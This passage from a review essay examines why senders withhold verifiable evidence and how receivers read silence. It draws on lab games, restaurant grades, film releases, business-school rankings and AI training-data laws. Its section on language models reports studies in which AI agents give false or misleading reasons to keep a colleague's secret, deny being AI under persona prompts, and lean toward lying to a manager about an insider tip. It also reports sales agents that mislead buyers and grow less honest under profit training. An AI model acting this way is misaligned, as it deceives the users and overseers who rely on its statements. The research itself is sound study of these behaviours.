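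People handled silence much better here, and Kirchsteiger and colleagues' preferred explanation is that people think differently about concealing their own choices than about concealing a random number, since a good record also shows that one is a decent person. They also tested whether people were more careful because a defection stayed on their record permanently. In extra sessions with 162 people, the record covered only the previous period, and the results hardly changed.

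The receiver's decision may matter as much. A first mover only has to decide whether to trust, and a rough suspicion is enough to make her avoid a partner who discloses nothing. In the secret-number game, the receiver has to decide exactly how suspicious to be. For disclosure to support cooperation, the record also has to be easy to interpret. Kirchsteiger and colleagues cite two experiments by Kamei (2017 and 2020) in which both players moved at once and the freedom to hide their records undermined cooperation. A record of defection is ambiguous in such a game, because the player may have been defending himself against partners he expected to defect.

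### When the sender can pick his evidence

A sender with plenty of evidence can show only the best of it instead of staying silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared the two strategies with 414 students. An urn was either red or yellow with equal probability. A ball from the red urn carried the letter A 45% of the time, compared with 10% for the yellow urn. The other balls carried B, C or D. The sender saw the urn's colour and the letters on $N$ balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to $K$ of them. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher the receiver's answer was, and the receiver did better the more accurate it was. $K$ was 1 or 3, and $N$ was either equal to $K$ or set at 10 or 50.

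Senders showed about two-thirds of their balls when they had no more than they were allowed to show. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they showed between 95% and 100% of the number allowed, but cherry-picked which ones.

Suppose the receiver sees a single A. If the sender had only one ball and would always show an A, the chance that the urn is red is

$$\frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.10} \approx 0.82,$$

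and receivers' average answer was indeed 0.82. If the sender had fifty balls, even a yellow urn would supply at least one A more than 99% of the time. A sender who always shows his best ball then reveals almost nothing, and the answer should be very close to 0.5. Receivers said 0.64. They understood that the sender had more to choose from, but didn't allow for it enough.

Farina and colleagues measured this error against senders' actual behavior in each condition. Receivers' answers were 10 to 15 percentage points too high after complete silence and 5 to 12 points too high after cherry-picked evidence. A simple model in which some receivers take both silence and evidence at face value can account for both errors. Cherry-picking did more damage overall because senders did it far more often than they stayed silent. A receiver who watches only for silence would therefore miss most of the damage.

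A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, didn't behave as the theory predicts. With a red urn they showed their best balls, but with a yellow one they held back good letters that would have misled the receiver, and often showed bad ones. When senders could show three balls out of fifty, 17% of them were deception-averse, and they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. Their silences are informative in an unusual way, since they may withhold favourable evidence precisely because they know the truth is unfavourable.

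This also weakens the case for compulsory disclosure, which would force these senders to show misleading evidence. Farina and colleagues simulated such a rule for the condition with one ball. The correlation between the truth and receivers' answers was 0.32 both with and without the rule, or 0.34 with it if receivers also found compulsory evidence easier to interpret.

Senders can misjudge receivers too. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to report instead of one. They expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers became no more suspicious.

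### Competing senders

The little evidence there is suggests that competition between senders does not make receivers more sceptical of silence, although it should if receivers judge one sender by another's openness. According to Kirchsteiger and colleagues, Sheth (2021) found that senders disclose more middling information when they compete, but that receivers are as naive as before. Penczynski and co-authors (2022) confirmed the effect on senders in a different game and found that competition can make receivers more naive.

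Competition can therefore lead senders to disclose more without making receivers any better at interpreting silence. A company that asks two AI systems for their records may learn more because the systems are competing for the contract, but these results give no reason to expect the company to draw the right conclusion about a system that declines.

### Silences that the games exclude

Receivers in the secret-number game knew that the sender had the number, could report it for free and wanted a high guess. Outside the laboratory they would have to estimate all of this, and they could react too strongly to silence instead of too weakly. A receiver who has learned from feedback to put silent senders close to the bottom of the scale will be too harsh on a group in which some senders have no evidence. The experiments show that people often react too little to a silence that the experimenter has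 made informative, but they can't show how informative any particular silence is elsewhere.

The games also make silence hard to miss. The receiver sees an empty box where a message should be and must guess before she can go on. Nothing prompts a diner to guess when a restaurant has no hygiene grade on its door, and she may never learn how clean the kitchen was.

In each of these experiments, senders chose whether to show the evidence and kept whatever they gained by hiding it. Nobody told them to stay silent. The experiments therefore do not show how people would react if an AI system declined to answer because its operator told it to, including whether they would hold the refusal against the system or the operator.

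## Experiments with language models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually works under instructions written by an operator. Experimenters can change one sentence of those instructions and run the same situation again. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such a change often determined whether a model disclosed or withheld a fact.

### A secret about a colleague

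*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company whose employees let personal AI agents plan their work on Slack. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have to split two tasks. One requires working with Bob, an engineer both women avoid because of his repeated harassment and sexist comments. Their agents can read private messages in which the women told friends about this and asked them not to pass it on.

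The women's only instruction to their agents is to handle the planning. Another agent chairs the discussion and asks any agent that refuses a task for "the actual obstacle". An agent trying to keep its user away from Bob can then give the true reason, give a misleading one, refuse to give any, or give in and take the task with Bob.

Taraz and colleagues varied the confidentiality instruction in the system prompt. They used seven models with published weights: DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and K3, and Qwen3.8 Flash. Each model played ten runs at each level of confidentiality. Alice's and Carol's agents both held the secret in each run, so 140 agents held it at each level.

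| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected with true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% (99 agents) | 21% | 38% |
| Don't reveal or hint at what your employee shared privately | 29% (41 agents) | 29% | 47% |
| Strong, specific ban on disclosing personal information | 1% (2 agents) | 28% | 41% |

The instruction also changes what a colleague can infer when an agent never mentions such a problem. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a secret like this one, and that agents without a secret never say anything that looks like a disclosure. If the agent has no confidentiality instruction, its silence lowers the chance to 23%. Under the strong ban the chance stays at 50%, because an agent with a secret almost never discloses it.

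However, only a minority of the agents that kept the secret openly declined to explain. Under the strong ban, about seven in ten gave a false or misleading reason, such as that Alice was especially well prepared for the other task. The disclosure game does not allow false reasons, and a colleague who hears a plausible one has no cue to be sceptical. One agent reasoned that anything it wrote would be either false or revealing, quoted *Hamlet* and sent no message.

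Agents that disclosed the secret despite the middle instruction usually did so without naming Bob. They checked their drafts for names and then posted something like "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me" in a channel that Bob reads and where everyone knew who was on the ticket. The agents had removed the name without considering what a reader could infer from the rest of the sentence.

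Taraz and colleagues also ran two closed models. At the middle level, GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases, while Claude Opus 5 rarely disclosed the secret but misdirected in 11 of 20. But GPT-5.6 Sol used an excuse in 8 of 10 runs when a variant of the task offered one, a movable meeting at the same time as Bob's. That variant had the stricter ban, which may account for part of the difference. All these rates come from one scenario, and the two agents in each run influenced each other, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would mislead people elsewhere. Neither problem is enough to explain the instruction's large effect on disclosure.

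### Whether a model discloses that it is an AI

In that experiment, the secret belonged to the user. Models can also withhold facts about themselves, and the simplest test is whether they admit to being an AI.

In *Disclosure by Design* (March 2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues asked six text models whether they were AI: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and Hume's EVI. Each model answered twenty versions of the question under 35 system prompts, ten times each. When the prompt only asked for a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though EVI did so much less often. When the prompt assigned a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most models disclosed less than 50% of the time. When it also forbade the model to say that it was an AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding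 "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of a prompt with this ban still left the rate below 25%.

These figures include both evasive answers and flat claims to be human, so they measure failure to disclose, not just silence. The test also used single questions in English, and several of the models were already old by publication. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in writing.

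*Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, a paper from December 2025, used a less direct question. It gave 16 open-weight models, chosen in August 2025, the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a classical musician or a small business owner, and asked how they had acquired their expertise. A truthful answer would mention training on text, while a model that stayed in character would invent a human background, such as medical school. Llama 3.3 70B disclosed that it was an AI in 4% of its answers, Microsoft's phi-4 in 61% and DeepSeek V3 in 74%.

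A follow-up with the neurosurgeon tested why the models often failed to disclose. With the original prompt, they disclosed 23.7% of the time. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised the rate only to 28.3%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 65.8%. Most of the models could therefore disclose but had not done so. The author explains that models follow specific instructions much more reliably than they apply a general principle of honesty. The effect wasn't universal. One Mistral model's rate rose by 90 percentage points, while Llama 4 Scout's fell by 8.

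### The operator's share and the developer's

When silence follows the prompt this closely, it is better evidence about whoever wrote the prompt than about the model. Suppose that one operator in ten forbids its model to say that it is an AI, and that the others use an ordinary assistant prompt. Suppose also that the model discloses 99% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 1.5% of the time under the ban. If a user asks and gets no disclosure, the chance that the operator has imposed a ban rises from 10% to

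$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.985}{0.1 \times 0.985 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 92\%.$$

From a model's silence, a user learns a lot about the operator but almost nothing about which of the six models she is talking to, because each of them fails to disclose at least 98.5% of the time under a ban on disclosure.

Disclosure depends more on the model when the prompt leaves it some discretion. In the professional roles, the 16 models' disclosure rates ranged from 2.8% to 73.6%, so the least open model was about 3.7 times as likely as the most open to not disclose. Model size, measured in parameters, explained very little of this variation. Training probably explains more. DeepSeek's V3 disclosed 74% of the time, while R1, which the company trained to reason at length before answering, disclosed 33% of the time. Models disclosed more readily as financial advisers than as neurosurgeons at the first question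 (31% against 3.5%), perhaps because developers train them to add disclaimers about financial advice. Such differences are evidence about what developers rewarded, whether or not they intended the result.

Language models sometimes conceal information without being told to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which a model trades shares on a secret tip about a merger and must then tell its manager, Amy, whether it received non-public information before the announcement. Answering "No" is false. One sentence in the prompt says either that Amy already knows about the tip or that she knows only what the model reports. Neither wording asks for concealment, and the experimenters kept the payoff neutral. Even so, a Gemma model's preference for "No" was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and a Qwen model's was 13 points higher.

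The models therefore responded to whether a false answer could mislead someone, which an operator's instruction can't explain. But the size of the effect depended on how the experimenters framed the question, and a follow-up on the exact wording used for Amy's knowledge was inconclusive. The effect is also a preference for a false answer, so it is only indirect evidence about silence.

### How well models keep a secret

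Unlike the sender in the disclosure game, a language model may not control exactly what the receiver learns, even when it tries to conceal something.

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, presented in May 2026) tested this with a party game called The Chameleon. Four players see a list of 16 words. Three know which one is the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player says one word in turn, and then everybody votes on who the chameleon is. If they identify the chameleon, it can still win by guessing the secret word. The informed players therefore have to hint at the word clearly enough to recognize one another, but not so clearly that the chameleon can work it out.

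GPT-5 played the chameleon, and the informed players were three copies of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3 32B. In a hundred games each, the informed players won between 0% and 6%. They would have done better by saying the same meaningless word every time. The vote would then have found the chameleon by luck one time in four, and the chameleon would have missed the word 15 times in 16, so they would have won

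$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 23\%$$

of games. Three copies of GPT-5 found the chameleon in 64 games and won none of them, because it guessed the word every time.

The 23% is a slightly unfair comparison, since it assumes the informed players agree in advance on their meaningless word. A player who tried this alone would look like the chameleon. The model playing the chameleon was also the best guesser of the six. Still, the hints must have revealed a lot for it to guess correctly at least 82% of the time.

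*SNEAK*, a benchmark from March 2026, found a similar weakness in messages meant for an ally who shares some context with the sender. The messages that were most helpful to the ally often revealed a lot to an adversary as well. Other language models played both the ally and the adversary, so people might have read the same messages differently.

The agents that hinted at Bob made the same kind of mistake. A model banned from stating a fact can still reveal it in other ways, and someone interpreting a model's refusal may learn more from the conversation around it. However, most of the models in the Chameleon game date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may leak less.

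### How models read other parties

Receivers have to ask what the other side knows and what it gains by hiding it. Language models do this unevenly.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had pairs of identical models haggle over groceries such as a bag of rice. The buyer's highest acceptable price was above the seller's lowest, so both could gain from a trade. Each side sent a message and a price in each of up to six rounds. Once the buyer's offer reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. In some games one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

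GPT-5.2 then rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so informed agents typically made misleading claims rather than just withholding information. In one game, a seller with a limit of \$1.29 described \$1.95 as a "fair price". The uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.7, on a scale where 2 meant evaluating claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. GPT-5.2 was also one of the players, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to take words like honesty as metaphors.

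Uninformed buyers kept between 58% and 70% of the gap, and uninformed sellers between 62% and 68%, despite trusting the other side's claims. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side should take most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price because it didn't know the other side's limit, and the informed side then moved towards that price. The outcome didn't depend on anyone seeing through the misleading claims. An informed agent that knows the other side's limit but can't use it is also a poor match for the sender in the unraveling argument, who calculates exactly how much he will lose by staying silent.

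Training for profit made the agents better at bargaining and less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points, even though deception was not part of the reward. With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. A buyer interpreting a sales agent's silence would therefore want to know what the developer had rewarded.

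*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, March 2026) studied markets in which a careful customer can work out the other side's intentions from the facts in front of her, whereas nobody in the groceries experiment could check a claim. Four copies of GPT-5.1 acted as experts, comparable to car mechanics, and four acted as customers. On average, half the customers had a small problem and half had a big one, but only the experts could tell which. A small repair cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while a big repair cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and she got 1.6 if she walked away.

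In one version of the market, the customer can see which repair she got, and the expert has to charge the listed price for it. She can then infer his incentives from his price list. Suppose one expert charges 3 for a small repair and 7 for a big one. He makes a profit of 1 on either, so he has no reason to cheat, and the customer can expect to gain 5. A second expert charges 3 and 6. He makes 1 on a small repair and nothing on a big one, so he will always do the small one. Despite his lower prices, the customer's expected gain from him is only 2, because half the time he leaves her problem unsolved.

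Customers who reasoned this way would force every expert to charge equal markups and be honest. GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked for low prices and ignored the markups. In markets that lasted 16 rounds, most customers learned to take part, but the experts kept cheating and the customers didn't discipline them. Making repairs visible worked no better than leaving the market unregulated. Experts almost stopped cheating only when their prompt told them to care about fairness or total welfare, although those told to care about fairness often sold big repairs to customers with small problems. These results come from one model, with 50 markets per condition for single-round play and 15 for repeated play. They suggest that a model can answer every comprehension question about a game correctly, as GPT-5.1 did, and still fail to account for why the other side chose its offer.

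### An enclave that deletes what it hears

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, and the buyer could then use it without paying. Conditional disclosure might solve this problem, and computer hardware can provide a version of it. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. In a design that Stephenson and colleagues proposed in 2025, the inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into an enclave. The enclave releases the invention and the payment commitment together if the agents make a deal, and otherwise deletes everything they told each other. The inventor's agent can then disclose the whole invention without risking theft, as long as the enclave is genuine and works.

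An agent can't see what hardware it is running on, so it has to rely on its prompt and the results of its tools. In March 2026, *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park) tested how ten models weighed such evidence. Each model acted for an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for the technical details of an invention. The prompt stated either that there was no enclave or that there was one. In two further conditions, the model also had to check for an attestation, a hardware-generated proof of which program is running, and the check either passed or failed. With ten inventions and five repetitions, this made 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0 (no details disclosed) to 1 (all details disclosed).

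| Model | No enclave | Enclave claimed | Claim and passed check | Claim and failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
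| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| All ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

On average, the bare claim raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passed check added only 0.023. A failed check pushed disclosure below the level with no enclave. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

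The average understates the effect of a passed check on most models because two of the older ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower it. In at least half of their runs with a passed check they disclosed nothing, though in others they disclosed a lot. Perhaps they sometimes reported the result of the check and stopped there. Without those two, mean disclosure rises from 0.26 with no enclave to 0.39 with the claim and 0.54 with the passed check, so the proof adds about as much again as the claim did.

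The experiment had no real enclave, and the "proof" was a short text in which the tool reported that the attestation was valid. The models could not check a signature themselves, so believing the tool meant trusting whoever had set it up, much as believing the bare claim meant trusting whoever had written the prompt. The prompt also summarized the theory of why disclosure in an enclave is safe, which may have made the models more open.

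GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were selling the same ten inventions. After a passed check, when disclosure should have been safe, GPT-5.2 disclosed nearly everything and Claude Opus 4.6 about a quarter. A buyer who applied the unraveling argument would wrongly infer that Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed less because its invention was weak, when the difference came from the models.

### The test that is missing

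No published experiment appears to have tested unraveling directly with language models as both senders and receivers. The closest is MixTalk, a game introduced in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, February 2026). A sender model combines claims that the receiver model can verify with claims that it can't, which is more realistic than the pure disclosure game but makes the effect of silence harder to isolate. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, June 2026), models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 judged historical criminal trials. The prosecution could gain from the order of the evidence, but the court eventually saw all of it, so the models never had to decide what missing evidence meant.

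A direct test could give one model a number from 1 to 5 that it can prove or withhold at no cost. A second model, told these rules, would guess the number for the same payoffs as in the secret-number game with people. The sender's prompt would contain no instruction about disclosure, permission to disclose, or an order to stay silent, and half of the receivers would see that prompt. Comparing the guesses after silence with the true average of the withheld numbers, with and without feedback, would show whether disclosure unravels between models and whether receivers account for a silence that an operator has ordered.

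## What firms and AI developers disclose in practice

Food makers, restaurants, business schools and film studios often hold evidence of quality that they could publish at almost no cost, and many of them withhold it. Researchers can count which firms disclosed and then examine the evidence the others held. But as Jin and colleagues point out, incomplete disclosure has several causes, so the count alone seldom shows which assumption of the unraveling theorem failed.

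### Salad dressing

The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required nutrition labels on most food products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings didn't, which is roughly what the theorem predicts. But the unlabelled dressings still varied a lot in fat content, and the fattest of them lost a significant share of their sales once labels were required.

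Shoppers therefore hadn't assumed that every unlabelled bottle was the fattest on the shelf. But rational shoppers could have produced the same drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that these shoppers were naive. In the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, silent types run from 0 to 0.2 and receivers estimate each of them at 0.1. If a law forces everyone to disclose, the types below 0.1 lose and those above it gain. To detect naivety, one would check whether the unlabelled dressings lost sales as a group, because rational shoppers are right about the group on average.

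Mathios describes disclosure in this market as credible and cheap, which counts against printing costs as the explanation for missing labels. Some makers may have had nothing to gain from a label because their customers liked a rich dressing. The new labels may also have led shoppers to think about fat for the first time. The sales figures can't distinguish these two explanations from naivety.

### Restaurant grades in Arizona

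Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, introduced voluntary restaurant hygiene grades in October 2011. An inspector arrives unannounced and, before starting, asks the manager whether she wants a grade from A to D on the county's website. If she declines, the website shows "not participating" instead. It still lists every violation, next to the chart for converting violations into grades, so a customer can work out the missing grade with some effort.

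*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) covers about 65,000 routine inspections from the first year and a half. Only 58% led to a posted grade. The rate was 66% for inspections that earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D, so silence was bad news, as the theory implies, but only slightly. The paper's percentages imply that about 61% of all inspections earned an A, compared with 49% of those where the restaurant declined to post its grade. A customer who saw "not participating" should therefore have lowered her estimate of the chance of an A by only about 12 percentage points. Assuming a D, as the theorem implies she should, would nearly always have been wrong.

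Among restaurants that earned an A at their latest inspection, those with no violations posted the grade less often (60%) than those with one to three minor violations (67%). Among B restaurants, the cleaner ones posted more often. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation for the lower rate among spotless A restaurants is countersignalling, with Yelp reviews serving the same role as the job applicant's reference. Of the A restaurants they could match to Yelp, 46% of those that didn't post had more than 60 reviews, compared with about 22% of those that did. The gap in posting rates between spotless and slightly flawed A restaurants was also wider among those with many or good reviews, and B restaurants showed no such pattern.

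They also tested whether fear of a bad grade led managers to decline. A manager can't be sure of her grade when she decides, but restaurants with erratic records were, if anything, slightly more likely to post. Managers with an A already on display were more likely to accept another grade, even though they risked losing the A.

The study has no data on sales or on what customers believed, so it can't show that anyone took a missing grade as a sign of confidence. A busy restaurant with hundreds of reviews may just not care about its grade. Countersignalling also explains only the seven-point dip. It doesn't explain why a third of the slightly flawed A restaurants declined to post, although they had the most to gain.

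Most of the silence may have more ordinary causes. Declining was the default, and sometimes the manager was out and the staff couldn't reach her. Restaurants also tended to repeat their previous decision. 81% of those that had posted last time did so again, and 71% of those that had declined did so again. Those inspected in the first three months, when local newspapers were covering the scheme, were still posting more often at their latest inspection (58% against 52%). These causes violate the assumption that disclosure is free, if the effort of deciding counts as a cost, and perhaps the assumption that receivers are paying attention. The data can't show how much each contributed.

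### Business-school rankings

A business school that does well in a magazine's ranking can say so on its website at almost no cost, and applicants can check the claim. In *Strategic Disclosure* (2014), Luca and Smith looked at the main web pages of 240 American schools in the spring of 2012 and found that 65% mentioned a ranking. The table groups the schools by their *U.S. News & World Report* rank, with percentages derived from the paper's regressions.

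| *U.S. News* rank | Mentions any ranking | Leaves out or blurs details of a ranking | Mentions accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 27% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 67% | 21% |
| 51–75 | 76% | 59% | 34% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 52% | 64% |
| Unranked | 66% | 45% | 78% |

Below the top 25, the first column looks like partial unraveling. At the top the pattern reverses, which Luca and Smith also attribute to countersignalling. They answer the earlier objection that applicants already know how good the top schools are by noting that a high rank brings even famous schools more applications, so applicants must learn something from it. But those applicants could see the rank in the magazine, and a school gains nothing by repeating it to people who have already read it there.

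They also found that business schools with more mentions in the *New York Times* were less likely to display a ranking. The paper reports an effect of 4.1 percentage points for each 1% increase in mentions, but this seems to be a mistake, because the regression uses the logarithm of mentions. If it is a natural logarithm, doubling the mentions lowers the share of schools displaying a ranking by about three percentage points. The data therefore show a modest effect of fame, and the contrast at the very top is based on about a dozen schools.

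The last column shows that the theorem can badly mislead a reader who applies it to one document at a time. The Association to Advance Collegiate Schools of Business accredits only about 5% of business schools worldwide, but these include almost every school in the sample. No top-ten school mentioned its accreditation. A reader who took this silence as bad news would have ranked the schools in almost exactly the reverse order.

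Schools were also vague, as sellers can be in Grossman's model. A school in 20th place might call itself "top 20", give a high rank without saying it was only for one region, or show a result from an earlier year. Of the schools that mentioned rankings, 72% did something like this. A sceptical applicant would read "top 20" as 20th. Luca and Smith suspect that many applicants don't, because other studies find that applicants respond to whether a school makes the first page of the rankings. Luca and Smith's own data cover only what the schools did.

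A newer study of 13 business school evaluations, which its author described in Poets&Quants (2026), measured prospective students' interest by where they sent their admission test scores. He argues that chasing a good result in every evaluation can be counterproductive. According to an earlier report in Poets&Quants, prospective students can treat a school's absence from a ranking as neutral, so a lower-status school may do better by staying out than by ranking poorly. This silence is ambiguous, however, because the school may have declined to take part or failed to qualify.

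### Films that critics couldn't see

Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens. When they don't, which the industry calls a cold opening, a filmgoer might reasonably suspect that the film is bad. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), covers the 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics before release. The suspicion was justified, since critics who later saw these films ranked them about 32 percentile points lower than the others.

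*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that films withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than reviewed films of the same quality, after controlling for critics' ratings, budget, advertising and many other factors. The two groups should have earned about the same if filmgoers had allowed for studios' tendency to withhold weak films. From 2000 to 2005, when studios withheld about 6% of films, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. It was large from 2006 to 2009, when they withheld 18%.

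This is the best field evidence of naive receivers, but studios choose which films to withhold from critics. They might choose films that critics hate and audiences enjoy, and horror and suspense were heavily overrepresented among the withheld films. Brown and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be causal, since withholding a masterpiece probably wouldn't increase its earnings.

Two further findings make selection less likely to be the full explanation. Audiences gave the withheld films lower ratings than the critics' scores predicted, which suggests disappointment. If studios had picked films that only critics disliked, audiences should have rated them higher than predicted. In an earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which used 856 films, withholding raised revenue by 15% in American cinemas but not abroad or on DVD. Reviews would normally have appeared by the DVD release.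 Neither finding shows whether filmgoers drew the wrong conclusion from the missing reviews or never noticed they were missing.

The studios' behaviour is odd too. If every filmgoer took a withheld film to be average, studios should have withheld every below-average film, or about half of them all, but they withheld only about a tenth. The draft estimated that filmgoers reason only one or two steps ahead, while studios acted as though audiences were much more sophisticated. Perhaps studios withheld more films after 2006 because they were learning how often they could do so without putting filmgoers off.

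### What a duty to disclose changes

If voluntary disclosure is incomplete, the obvious remedy is to require it. The salad-dressing study shows that mandatory disclosure can change what people buy. Showing that it makes them better off is harder, and the most famous example has not held up well. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene and hospital cases of food poisoning fell by 20%.

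Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, retested this result using more hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors had to report. They found that it did not hold once they improved the data and method. One problem was the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, because the normal fall in illness afterward could look like an effect of the cards. Their criticism is about illness and doesn't settle whether the cards changed where people ate.

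Educating receivers might be an alternative to mandatory disclosure, but there is now little evidence for one proposed way of doing it. In an early VoxEU account of the secret-number experiment, the experimenters proposed telling consumers how often firms at each level of quality disclose, and reported that this had worked in the laboratory. In their later sessions, described above, they found no significant improvement from such statistics.

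A disclosure duty also needs enforcement. Proposals to make AI developers describe their data are often modeled on food labels, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well those labels work. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008, it won two court injunctions over misleading labels. Duties can also backfire. After a law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because overreporting sesame is less risky for a company than underreporting it.

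### What developers publish about training data

Disclosure by AI developers often concerns what went into their training data. California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted work. The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from developers of general-purpose models. It is unclear whether anyone can check these summaries.

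Outsiders mostly can't learn about a model's training data by examining the finished model, according to Shen and colleagues, whose paper has the subtitle "Three Disclosure Fallacies". They can sometimes test whether a particular text was in the data, for instance by measuring whether the model predicts it unusually well. But a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it, so a failure to reproduce the text proves little. Reproducing it isn't conclusive either, because models sometimes complete a passage word for word although it wasn't in their training data. Nobody can learn from a model's answers whether the people in the data consented, or what the workers who labelled it earned.

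Completeness is the hardest part of a disclosure to check. If a developer lists twenty data sources, an outsider may be able to confirm some of them, but she could find an omitted one only by guessing what it was. A claim to have listed every source is like Milgrom's "I have reported everything I know," but outsiders lack the means of verification he assumed. Shen and colleagues consider letting outsiders ask whether a given document is in the dataset. No current policy requires this, and checking the answers would still take access to the data.

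A dataset summary is therefore closer to costly misreporting than to verifiable disclosure, and how close depends on the penalties. Fines under the EU's law can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and according to Shen and colleagues, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would most likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to \$2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can't collect those penalties, and they would have to show that the failure to disclose harmed them, which is harder than showing harm from the use of their work.

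An honest summary could help a copyright owner to sue. If it raises the risk of a \$10 million judgment by one percentage point, the expected cost is \$100,000, which equals the maximum penalty for forty violations. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. In the terms used earlier, AB 2013 adds a small concealment cost but leaves a much larger disclosure cost in place.

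A developer's silence about its training data is weak evidence that its data are worse than its competitors'. Many developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, so most would face similar legal risks if they disclosed what they used. A sceptical reader who sees only "publicly available online content" can assume that this includes copyrighted books and personal information. She would often be right, but that wouldn't help her choose between developers. Training-data summaries might distinguish developers better if the format were fixed, as in the EU's template, because an empty box on a standard form is easier to notice than a missing sentence on a company's website.

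### How indices score a silent developer

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University in 2023, scores companies on whether they publish each of 100 kinds of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) reported an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and included some companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the first time.

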